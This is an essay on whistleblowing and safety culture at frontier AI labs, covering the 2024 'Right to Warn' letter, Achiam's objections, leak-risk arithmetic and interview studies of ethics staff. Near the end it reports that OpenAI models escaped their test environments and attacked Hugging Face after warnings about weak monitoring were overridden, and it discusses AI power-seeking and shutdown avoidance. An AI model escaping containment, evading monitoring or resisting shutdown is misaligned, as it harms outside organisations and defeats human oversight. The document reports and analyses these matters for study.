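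OpenAI also kept some financial leverage. Shareholders in a private company often need its permission to sell their shares. CNBC found that in at least two rounds of sales, OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity but former employees only $2 million. OpenAI told CNBC that everyone now got the same offers and that it did "not expect to change" this. An employee who resigned around that time wrote on an internal channel that "my trust in them has been completely broken". In July some OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality agreements had broken federal whistleblower law. AIWI found no public record of any action by the commission.

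### The letter of 4 June 2024

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge and compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI companies know much about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, it argues, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop these employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks come from conduct that is still legal.

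The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
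3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The fourth principle has limits. The signatories accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, whether it had failed or whether a disclosure was necessary. In practice the employee would decide first, and others would argue about it afterwards. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the anonymous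 hotline the company had run since April 2024. But the signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an outside body, so by their standard OpenAI's employees did not yet have to try an internal process first.

Time reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of any lab to give his name. He wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about at either company and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

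Some readers complained that the signatories revealed little. Platformer found only one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft first denied this, then withdrew its denial. Casey Newton, Platformer's editor, accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a machine-safety centre at Northwestern University, objects that former employees were worrying about a piece of paper when they should have been warning people about the dangers of AI. But the signatories were asking for permission to say more, so they could hardly prove their case by saying it first.

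### Achiam's objection

In a thread that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Achiam told the letter's signatories they were making "a serious error". But he called the letter's spirit sensible, thought public discussion of the risks was critically important, and wrote that whistleblower protections "have to exist in some form". He would have been content with a narrower request for a right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material. The first and third principles are close to that, so his objection is essentially to the fourth.

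His first reason was that a lab's secrets can be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the person who releases them means well. He thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose information on their own judgement, which he called "obviously crazy".

His second reason was about trust. He said that labs have always let their staff worry about AI risk in public, and that lab leaders have even supported this. In exchange, staff must respect "just one red line" by never sharing confidential information. He argued that the letter "disrupts a delicate and important trust equilibrium" because it seeks protection for people who cross that line, and that product teams would then stop inviting safety staff to meetings and sensitive discussions. Achiam imagined a safety researcher holding up a flag to announce that she would scuttle the launch, or attack it afterwards, whenever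 she felt morally obliged to.

If all four claims are true, a right to warn would leave safety staff knowing less about the risks they could warn the public of. The first two claims are about how labs already behave, and there is now considerable evidence on both.

### Do labs tolerate public worry?

AI labs tolerate a good deal of public dissent from staff, including statements that few industries would allow from a senior employee. The evidence for this is stronger now than when Achiam wrote. Fortune (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, two serving employees publicly backed some of what he said. One of them, the alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

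In July 2026 employees of several labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public call for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Achiam and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Many people were nervous about signing, even though some of the most senior people in the industry had given their names. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir took on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

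Mowshowitz thought the freedom Achiam described was "pretty great to the extent it is real", but he was unsure how real it was. He noticed that OpenAI's current employees did not talk in public as if they could express views close to his own.

The labs seem to be more tolerant of warnings that AI in general is dangerous than of criticism of their own conduct. In October 2025 an employee of Encode, a three-person policy non-profit, accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded in public that "this doesn't seem great", as Fortune (2025) reported. He began by saying that the remark was "possibly a risk to my whole career". His career survived, and Mowshowitz still counted him among OpenAI's key figures the following July. But he had revealed no confidential information, so he evidently thought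 he could be punished even without leaking anything.

### Is confidentiality the only red line?

The exit agreements are the clearest evidence against Achiam's description. Until a few weeks before his thread, OpenAI was asking departing staff to agree not to criticize the company, even on the basis of public information. His description might still have been true of people who stayed, but they knew they would leave one day, and some of them must have heard what was in the agreements.

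Barnes lists three pressures that keep researchers from criticising labs openly. The first is confidentiality agreements, which fits Achiam's account. The second is labs' informal power over people who annoy them. A lab can be less keen to collaborate with critics, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, make life harder for their friends on the staff or lie about them to other employees. The third is that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. If Barnes is right about informal power, employees who criticise a lab can suffer for it even if they reveal nothing confidential.

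Another problem is that staff may not know what they are allowed to share, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal for an alleged leak suggests. In a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarises, Aschenbrenner says that after a serious security incident he gave the board an earlier memo, which warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. The personnel department gave him a formal warning for sharing it. The leak that OpenAI later cited was a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. He says the company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public. He also says someone told him that the security memo was the reason he was being fired instead of warned again.

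This is only Aschenbrenner's account, and Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later. If it is accurate, Aschenbrenner suffered for taking a concern to the board, which even Achiam's rule allows. Either way, the employer decides what counts as confidential, often afterwards, and the same disagreement has come up since. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", and that they deny the company's claims.

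### Whose trust does the letter put at risk?

Achiam was right that the trust exists and that people value it. Barnes says the threat to her equity never affected her decisions, but having signed the release probably did. "I want to have a reputation for abiding by things I signed", she writes, so that labs can trust her with confidential information. Evaluators like METR depend on such a reputation for access, much as safety staff do.

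The signatories replied that the public had no part in this arrangement. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, pointed out that AI companies reassure people mainly through voluntary commitments, which outsiders cannot check. He thought OpenAI's safety framework was thorough and well drafted. But the teams that applied it worked under great commercial pressure, and if managers gave them too little time, they might have nobody to complain to except those managers. An employee who found that the company had broken a commitment would be in the same position. If colleagues trust each other to keep the breach quiet, they may get on well, but outsiders will still believe that the company kept its word.

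According to Mowshowitz's summary of their posts, two other signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, argued that the real aim of the fourth principle was to get companies to build a good internal process. OpenAI, at least, would probably not build one unless it faced the prospect of public disclosure if it failed to. If the process worked, employees would use it, and public disclosures should be rare. On this view, Achiam was judging the principle by what would happen if companies ignored the rest of the letter.

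Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought the signatories were plainly not asking for carte blanche and that the first three principles should be uncontroversial, but that the fourth would do more harm than good. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be believed, and he expected the threat of disclosure to cause a lot of damage. He preferred to keep the rule against leaking, and thought that someone who believes the danger is great enough should break it and accept the consequences. He described this as a duty to warn in place of a right.

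Mowshowitz did not think every consequence was fair. He distinguished dismissal from the loss of equity and from a lawsuit, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm. The distinction is sensible because an employee who expects to lose her job over a leak already has a strong reason to be sure of her facts, and the threat of financial ruin adds little except fear. The weakness of his solution is that it relies on people willing to make large sacrifices, and for years hardly anyone leaving OpenAI would refuse even to sign the exit agreement.

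### Would product teams shut safety staff out?

The safety researcher with Achiam's flag is making two different threats, that she might argue against a launch in the meeting and that she might talk about it in public later. Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, replied to him by describing her own experience with the first. Colleagues had asked her to join launch discussions and raise ethical concerns, knowing that she could delay or stop the launch. She wrote that they did this because they did not want to launch with a serious problem and because "they trust me to be reasonable". Mowshowitz agreed with her that stopping a bad launch is part of the job.

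Askell's reply addresses only part of Achiam's worry, because she did not say that her colleagues would still invite her if they thought she might go to the press. She mentioned that Anthropic has an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety framework, which gives a worried employee an alternative to the press. Her colleagues seem to rely on her judgement more than on her silence, and someone with good judgement might still go public once in a career, over something terrible. Achiam would probably answer that a product manager cannot tell in advance whose judgement is that good.

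The later careers of the signatories count against the strongest version of his prediction. According to AIWI, Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler have joined Anthropic, where Ziegler works on stress-testing its alignment methods. Publicly asking for a right to warn did not keep them out of frontier labs. But they may still be left out of launch meetings, and nobody knows how the anonymous signatories fared. More importantly, these people only asked for the right. AIWI's account of the aftermath describes new policies at OpenAI and Anthropic but mentions no company that has promised to tolerate the public release of confidential information.

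### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can make the disagreement more exact. Suppose a product team is deciding whether to invite a safety researcher to review a launch. There is a 10% chance that she will catch a flaw the team would otherwise miss, and catching it is worth 50 units to the team because it avoids an embarrassing recall. The invitation is therefore worth 5 units on average. If she leaks what she learns, the team loses 200 units, so it will invite her only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 2.5% (5 divided by 200).

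The flaw could also hurt people outside the company. Suppose catching it spares the public another 150 units of harm. The invitation is then worth 20 units (10% of 200) to everyone combined, and it is worth making as long as the chance of a leak is below 10%.

| Chance of a leak | Net value to the team | Net value to team and public |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +3 | +18 |
| 5% | −5 | +10 |
| 12% | −19 | −4 |

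If the chance of a leak is 1%, the team invites her and everyone gains. At 12% it leaves her out, and even a public-spirited observer would agree. Between 2.5% and 10%, leaving her out is good for the team and bad for the public. This can happen without anyone on the team being careless or hostile, because the team suffers all the harm from a leak and gets only a quarter of the benefit of catching a flaw.

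Achiam and the signatories disagree about how the letter would affect the chance of a leak. A promise not to retaliate should raise it by making leaking less risky for the employee, while a trustworthy process for complaints should lower it by giving her an alternative. Achiam expected the first effect to be larger, and the signatories expected the second to be larger. If the team's estimate began at 2%, the letter might raise it to 4%, and she would lose her invitation, or lower it to 1%, and she would be more welcome than before. Neither side offered any measurement, and it is hard to see how they could have before a company had tried it.

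### How one leak affects other people

Colleagues usually cannot tell exactly how likely a particular person is to leak, so they judge her partly by how people like her have behaved. Suppose eleven safety researchers each advise a different team, and every team puts the chance of a leak at 2%. At that risk, each team expects to gain 1 unit from inviting its researcher, so it invites her. Then one of the eleven leaks. The teams double their estimate to 4%, and each now expects to lose 3 units, so they stop inviting the other ten researchers, who leaked nothing.

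At a 4% chance of a leak, each of those invitations would still have been worth 12 units to the team and the public together. Ten lost invitations therefore mean a loss of 120 units in a single round of launches, on top of the 200 the company lost from the leak. The leak would have to prevent more than 320 units of harm to be worthwhile, and more still if the teams stayed suspicious for longer. The person who leaks might weigh the 200 carefully but overlook the 120, because that loss falls on her colleagues' work and on people who never learn that a flaw went unnoticed.

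This may be why the angriest response to the letter came from Achiam, who cared about AI risk himself. A product manager loses little if he stops inviting safety staff, but another safety advocate could lose access because of a stranger's decision. Achiam ended his response by wishing that "the own-goals from smart, virtuous people" would stop. The damage is probably smallest for someone like Askell, whose colleagues know her well enough not to judge her by what others do. It would be greatest for new employees and in large companies.

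### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that the team fixes every flaw the researcher finds. If the team fixed only half, both thresholds would halve, to 1.25% for the team and 5% for the team and public together. Access would also be worth half as much, so safety staff would have less reason to protect it by staying silent, and little reason if the company nearly always ignored their warnings.

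It also treats all leaks as equally bad and the company's loss as their only harm. Achiam's first argument was that some secrets are dangerous in themselves. If a leak also gave criminals a technique that harmed the public by another 200 units, the wider threshold would fall from 10% to 5%. A leak that alerted people to a danger and spared them 100 units of harm would raise it to 20%. The fourth principle covers only confidential information related to risk, which should favour leaks that warn the public, but a detailed description of a dangerous ability could easily both warn the public and help criminals.

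Most importantly, the team has some control over the risk of a leak, because the researcher is much more likely to go public if it dismisses a serious warning than if it listens. A team that expects her to speak out if ignored has an extra reason to fix the problems she finds, but also a reason to keep her from finding them. Its choice will depend on how easily it can exclude her, and in a lab that relies on trust, it can usually do that by not inviting her.

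## How do colleagues and managers see the people who argue for safety?

Product teams in AI labs can often choose whom they consult before a launch, so what safety staff learn depends partly on what those teams think of them. Hardly anyone has studied this relationship in frontier labs, but researchers have studied a similar one in large technology firms, where ethics and "responsible AI" staff try to keep products from being unfair, opaque or invasive of privacy. Most of the evidence comes from the advocates themselves, who told interviewers how they thought colleagues saw them.

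### What researchers have studied

Three interview studies look closely at these jobs. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes "ethics owners", the people who handle ethics across a company. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines what helps or hinders such work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how ethics staff win over product teams when they have little authority.

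| Study | Interviews | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, plus fieldwork | Mostly team leaders and senior staff, at companies with over 1,000 employees and offices in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | Staff of 19 organisations, 21 of them based in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, plus about 40 hours observing public events | Mostly ethics staff, with four machine-learning workers for comparison |

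These samples are small, and none is random. Ali and her co-authors approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the most sensitive stories may be missing.

Most of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed found product teams agreeable. Kate (all the names in the study are pseudonyms) said that people typically told her, "I'm happy to help you." To get the product side's view, the researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company. The sample is too small to prove much, but many colleagues may have no opinion of ethics staff because they have never come across any.

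A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that colleagues value ethics work but companies often don't prioritise it. It covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the older studies, lone enthusiasts often did the ethics work as best they could. Since 2023 more companies have created specialised jobs for it, and more of the other staff say that it matters. Yet more than 120 of the papers mention that companies often give it lower priority than the rest of AI development. The number of papers doesn't show how many companies do this. Nearly all the evidence is what people told researchers, and only two of the papers report controlled experiments.

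No comparable study of frontier-lab staff seems to have appeared by December 2026. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers, has set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. It covers what keeps people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns, but no results seem to be public yet.

The findings from ordinary technology firms may not fully apply to frontier labs. Safety staff at these labs are often accomplished machine-learning researchers, which should earn them more respect than a philosopher gets at an advertising company. But the worst dangers they warn about have not happened yet, whereas a biased hiring tool harms people now and a test can show it.

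### The expert who improves the product

Kate rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, because she thinks the words are loaded. She tells them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." The ethics owners in Metcalf and colleagues' study often described their work the same way, since it involves reviewing a product in depth. Amanda Askell says colleagues at Anthropic asked her to join launch discussions, which suggests that people in frontier labs can also earn a reputation for improving products.

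Technical standing helps safety advocates a great deal. In some of the companies Metcalf and colleagues studied, people treated engineers as the best judges of whether a hypothetical harm could happen, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. An advocate who can argue on technical grounds is harder to dismiss. Deng and colleagues found that people trained in ethics, law or design often struggle to turn principles into instructions that engineers can use. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team reportedly depended on Ilya Sutskever's standing to win arguments over chips. Labs also compete fiercely for the best researchers, which gives a few people bargaining power that a policy analyst lacks.

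Getting a respectful hearing depends on more than skill. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that engineering culture made it acceptable to "tear people down". When this happened to her, she felt she had to be "very thoughtful and diplomatic and graceful" in reply. Several interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence that speaking up is riskier for some people than for others.

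A good reputation also has to last through changes of staff. James, an intern at a large technology company, had three bosses in three months. Frontier labs have grown so fast that few colleagues there have known each other for long. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that he was by then "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

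A reputation for useful advice helps most when the advice is about how to build something. Several of Ali's interviewees described a feature with an ethical problem where the right solution was not to use AI for it at all. That is hard to sell to a product team as a better product, and a six-month delay to the next frontier model would be even harder to present that way.

### The obstacle to a launch

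A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that an ethics process must not be "a massive roadblock that adds no value", or "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". A team can like an advocate and still not want to hear from them in the week before a launch. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, remembered no hostility when she made suggestions to product teams, only "this pressure to get this thing out".

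Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and companies judge their staff on launches, revenue and user numbers. A product manager who postpones a launch to fix a flaw may miss his own targets, while most of the benefit goes to users or to the company as a whole. Senior managers also have little reason to take the advocate's side. Morgan, a former ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatens someone's launch.

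Teams also make ethics staff more of an obstacle by consulting them too late. They often asked for advice after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any change was expensive. Even tactful advisers will usually bring bad news at the worst moment if they are consulted this late. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought that most of the anger would disappear if teams asked earlier.

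Some of the drawbacks that teams fear may not be real. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, often met engineers who expected a fairer model to be less accurate. In his experience, the changes that ethics staff suggested did not reduce accuracy, though he had an interest in believing this. An advocate may have to spend much of a first meeting calming fears about a loss of accuracy that nobody has measured.

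Arguing for safety can also hurt the advocate professionally. Eleven of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study did their responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. Sam told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to call loudly for a slowdown because the company's process didn't provide for one.

### The believer in unlikely disasters

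Siva, a director at a large technology company, bristled when Ali and colleagues asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said he had not needed to because the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, including in Siva's part of the business. He would probably have thought that an employee who raised the subject was worrying about nothing.

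In frontier labs, colleagues can disagree widely about what is likely. A manager who thinks, as Yann LeCun did in 2024, that human-level AI is decades away will think a colleague preparing for catastrophe within a few years has got the science wrong. People who expect rapid progress also don't all share the same fears. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the people building frontier AI, lists several outlooks, including optimism about what AI will do for humanity, a belief that technology largely sets its own course, and a hope of building a worthy successor to the human race. Someone who thinks the course is already set may accept that a danger is real and still see no point in slowing down one company.

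Advocates find it hard to prove such colleagues wrong, because a prevented harm leaves little trace. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of good measures of their impact was one of their biggest problems. James's team had the job of finding evidence that his company would lose more money without a safeguard than with one, but he did not think he ever saw evidence that concrete.

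Warning about rare dangers is especially likely to damage an advocate's reputation. Suppose a researcher warns before each of ten launches that there is a 5% chance of a serious accident. She is right about the odds, and the company launches every time. The chance of no serious accident in ten launches is about 60% (0.95^10), so her colleagues will more likely than not remember ten false alarms. Another researcher might give the same warnings when the true chance is only 0.1%. He would be exaggerating fiftyfold, but his record would probably look the same as hers. Colleagues who judge the two by results will need many launches, or an accident, to tell them apart.

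### The colleague with loyalties elsewhere

Companies often create ethics jobs because outsiders have criticised them. Nearly everyone in Metcalf and colleagues' study named outside pressure as a main reason for their role, and part of the job was to bring that criticism into the company. One participant, an ethics specialist at a global software provider, spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising her own industry, and engineers sometimes tried to troll her on Twitter.

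The way advocates argue can also strengthen the suspicion. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative newsroom. This can work well because every manager understands the harm of bad publicity, but it also reminds the others that someone in the room could tell ProPublica.

The suspicion that safety advocates might leak sometimes has some basis. Dave left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would "need to be the whistleblower", with no protection. He was not planning to leak anything, but he had thought about it, and a perceptive manager might have guessed that he had.

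Managers at frontier labs have further reasons to doubt the loyalty of safety staff. Many safety staff have friends and former colleagues in the wider safety community, and everyone at OpenAI knows that a senior safety advocate helped remove the chief executive in November 2023. Some advocates also expect each other to be loyal to the lab, as Sutskever did when he objected to Helen Toner's article.

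### OpenAI's response to two warnings

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed a warning to top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the story, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations.

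The executives did answer the warning, so the headline's "ignored" is not quite right. They treated it as a threat to a release date, much as product managers do in the interview studies. The Times did not report the two employees' jobs, so the executives may not have thought of them as safety advocates.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a summary on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives a fuller version of OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company took every safety report and concern seriously and had dedicated internal channels for them. He accepted that it needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had already slowed some AI development. OpenAI, which had earlier refused to risk its schedule for closer monitoring, had also paused the release of a model called GPT-6.1.

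Hindsight makes the executives look worse than they may have looked at the time. Reporters looked for warnings after an accident, and nobody writes about the warnings that came to nothing. Judging the executives fairly would require knowing how many similar emails they received and how many proved right. But the two employees only wanted the company to watch its most capable models more closely during tests, which is a sensible precaution even for someone who thinks an escape is unlikely.

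Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded them too, when they reported flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and could have exposed users' chats. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately. If the researchers are right, the two employees' reputation was probably not the reason they failed, because OpenAI seems to have treated security warnings in much the same way whoever sent them.

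It is also unclear whether a better reporting channel would have helped, since the employees had already reached top executives. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which it says protects employees' right to raise safety issues. The previous month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had given the company's written safety framework 25% for "speak-up culture", because the framework mentioned such a policy without guaranteeing anonymity or freedom from retaliation. That score rates a document, so it is little evidence of how managers react when someone writes to them.

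### Testimony from people who left and people who stayed

Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He argued that the company relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as its systems become more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. There are good reasons to listen to Robinson, since he was close to the launches and no longer has a manager to please. But people who resign in protest have usually had a bad experience and have to explain to themselves and others why they gave up the job.

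Some also build a new career on their criticism. Of six named whistleblowers whose later lives AIWI followed, three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability. Such people have a professional interest in the problem being serious, although most probably founded their organisations because they already thought it was serious. Speaking out does not reliably lead to success, though, and another of the six won a legal case but cannot find work.

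Employees who stay have salaries, shares and friendships to protect, and they may want to believe that staying was right. Many are cautious even when a researcher promises anonymity. Only 11 of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study let the interviewers record them. Some of the 26 left their organisations within the following year, so a current employee who seems calm in an interview may be about to resign.

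Safety advocates have more reason to stay at a lab when their managers listen to them. Current staff will therefore tend to describe managers who listen, and former staff managers who don't, even if everyone is honest and worked in the same building.

Anonymous sources avoid some of these problems, but readers cannot judge the motives of people they cannot identify. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI selected the cases, so they don't show how common such disclosures are. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. That may well be true, but the campaigners were using the claim to support their appeal.

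The emails the Times saw are better evidence than most of this testimony. The two employees wrote them before anyone knew what the models would do, and the executives who replied did not know outsiders would read the exchange.

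## Why do some safety staff criticise the wider safety community?

Some safety staff in AI labs agree with managers that safety campaigners exaggerate, and a few have said so bluntly in public. Joshua Achiam's views are the best documented because he posted them for years while working at OpenAI. He believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he has often objected to what others who believe this predict and propose, and to how they argue, as he did with the right-to-warn letter.

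### Achiam's career and a correction

Achiam came to OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and stayed as a safety researcher. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that Musk had called him a jackass in front of colleagues during an argument about AI safety (秦, 2026, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*). Several colleagues, including Dario Amodei, thanked him afterwards, and he received a golden statue of a jackass for standing up to Musk.

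Altman named Achiam head of mission alignment on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati announced her departure, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Data Phoenix, it was also supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with that mission. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist. On 8 July he announced that he would leave on 24 July. He gave no particular reason, but wrote that people could now work for the same mission outside a frontier lab.

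Soon after Joshua Achiam's 2024 appointment at OpenAI, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company's new head of alignment had lectured effective altruists that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real. Mowshowitz had misread Achiam's job title and posts. He apologised a week later in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, admitting that he had not searched for Achiam's other comments and had tried to contact him in a way that didn't work. The article discusses several years of Achiam's posts, quoting them with their dates, and Achiam checked a draft for major errors. Mowshowitz still chose which posts to discuss, and he disagrees with many of them.

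### One in a million

Achiam has said repeatedly that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. In April 2023 he called the risk "real, even if unlikely", and in March 2024 he called unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible". But he had earlier put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years, by about 2032, at one in a million. He said only that the chance over the next hundred years was "much less than 100%". He thought anyone who put the odds of AGI immediately and intentionally killing everyone at 5–10% or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly".

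He worried more about routes to disaster that he thought others neglected. Humanity might gradually change into something else, or people might ask a helpful, obedient AI to solve a scientific problem and then use the solution to build a superweapon.

Achiam explains the outlook behind these estimates in *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*. On the first view, the future is like a chaotic system, in which small differences in what people do now decide whether everything is saved or lost. On the second, it is like a gas, in which countless small events average out. On this view, many AI systems arrive gradually, the worst outcomes are improbable, and things will most likely go well if enough scientists care about safety. He joked that people with the first view think the others are asleep at the wheel, while people with the second think the others need a lot of therapy. He described his own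 position as roughly 10% the first view and 90% the second.

Mowshowitz accepted that the one-in-a-million estimate was narrower than it sounded, since everyone could be alive in 2032 and already doomed. He still found it alarming, because he did not see how anyone could be that sure of their understanding of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that Achiam was 99% sure of his own picture of AI, and that extinction by 2032 was impossible if he was right. If the chance of extinction was 1% if he was wrong, the total would be one in 10,000 (1% × 1%), a hundred times his estimate. The estimate looks even stranger given Achiam's essay, which seemed to give the chaotic view a 10% chance of being true. Taken literally, that would mean extinction by 2032 was no likelier than one in 100,000 even on that view, though he may have meant the percentages more loosely.

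They also disagreed about method. Achiam wanted people to discuss how likely particular scenarios were. Mowshowitz answered that this approach tends to count as safe everything that nobody has thought of, whereas he expects bad outcomes unless people work to prevent them.

Part of the disagreement is technical. Many alignment researchers believe in instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In March 2023 Achiam argued that nobody had shown this. For every goal of the form "make X happen", there is a longer goal of the form "make X happen by exactly these steps", and an AI with the longer goal has no reason to gather resources along the way. If nearly all possible goals are of the longer kind, a small error in training will almost never produce a dangerous one. Achiam left open whether they are and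 said the question needed investigating.

Mowshowitz agreed that such goals are possible, but thought it absurd to suppose that they make up nearly all the goals an AI might plausibly have. Most people spend much of their lives on things they want only as a means to something else. His argument is stronger, because the number of possible goals is little guide to which ones training produces, and companies want agents that get results without detailed instructions. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 took steps that nobody had prescribed. That doesn't show that they wanted power, but it suggests that labs aren't building AIs that keep to a fixed list of steps.

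### Would ordinary safety engineering be enough?

In March 2021 Achiam wrote that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, by which he meant finding the hazards, deciding which matter most and explaining the analysis clearly. He called the wholesale rejection of these practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. He counted himself among the people worried about existential risk, but accepted that most of them would reject his way of preventing it.

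He developed the idea in April 2023. He argued that safety researchers mostly prepare for an AI that takes power by stealth or force, but market forces favour giving AI power freely. He therefore thought it useless to ask in general how to detect power-seeking, and said researchers should study the actual decisions that AI will make, such as how to stop a system that manages money from risking enormous losses, or how to limit what it spends on its own retraining.

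Mowshowitz agreed that people would hand over power and that ordinary safety practices were necessary. He thought that someone who believed strongly in those practices was doing a lot of good at OpenAI. But he thought they were insufficient, because the threats are much broader than those other engineers face and customers want general-purpose agents with loosely defined tasks. Achiam had also suggested that AI would have little reason to compete with people who gave it what it wanted. Mowshowitz replied that the competition would come from everyone sending out an AI to get ahead of everyone else.

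The escape at OpenAI gives some support to both positions. Two employees had asked for closer monitoring, a very ordinary safety precaution that might have caught the problem. But executives put the release schedule first, and Mowshowitz had warned in 2024 that "standard safety policies cannot be assumed". The episode does not show whether such precautions would be enough for a much more capable system, even if a lab always took them.

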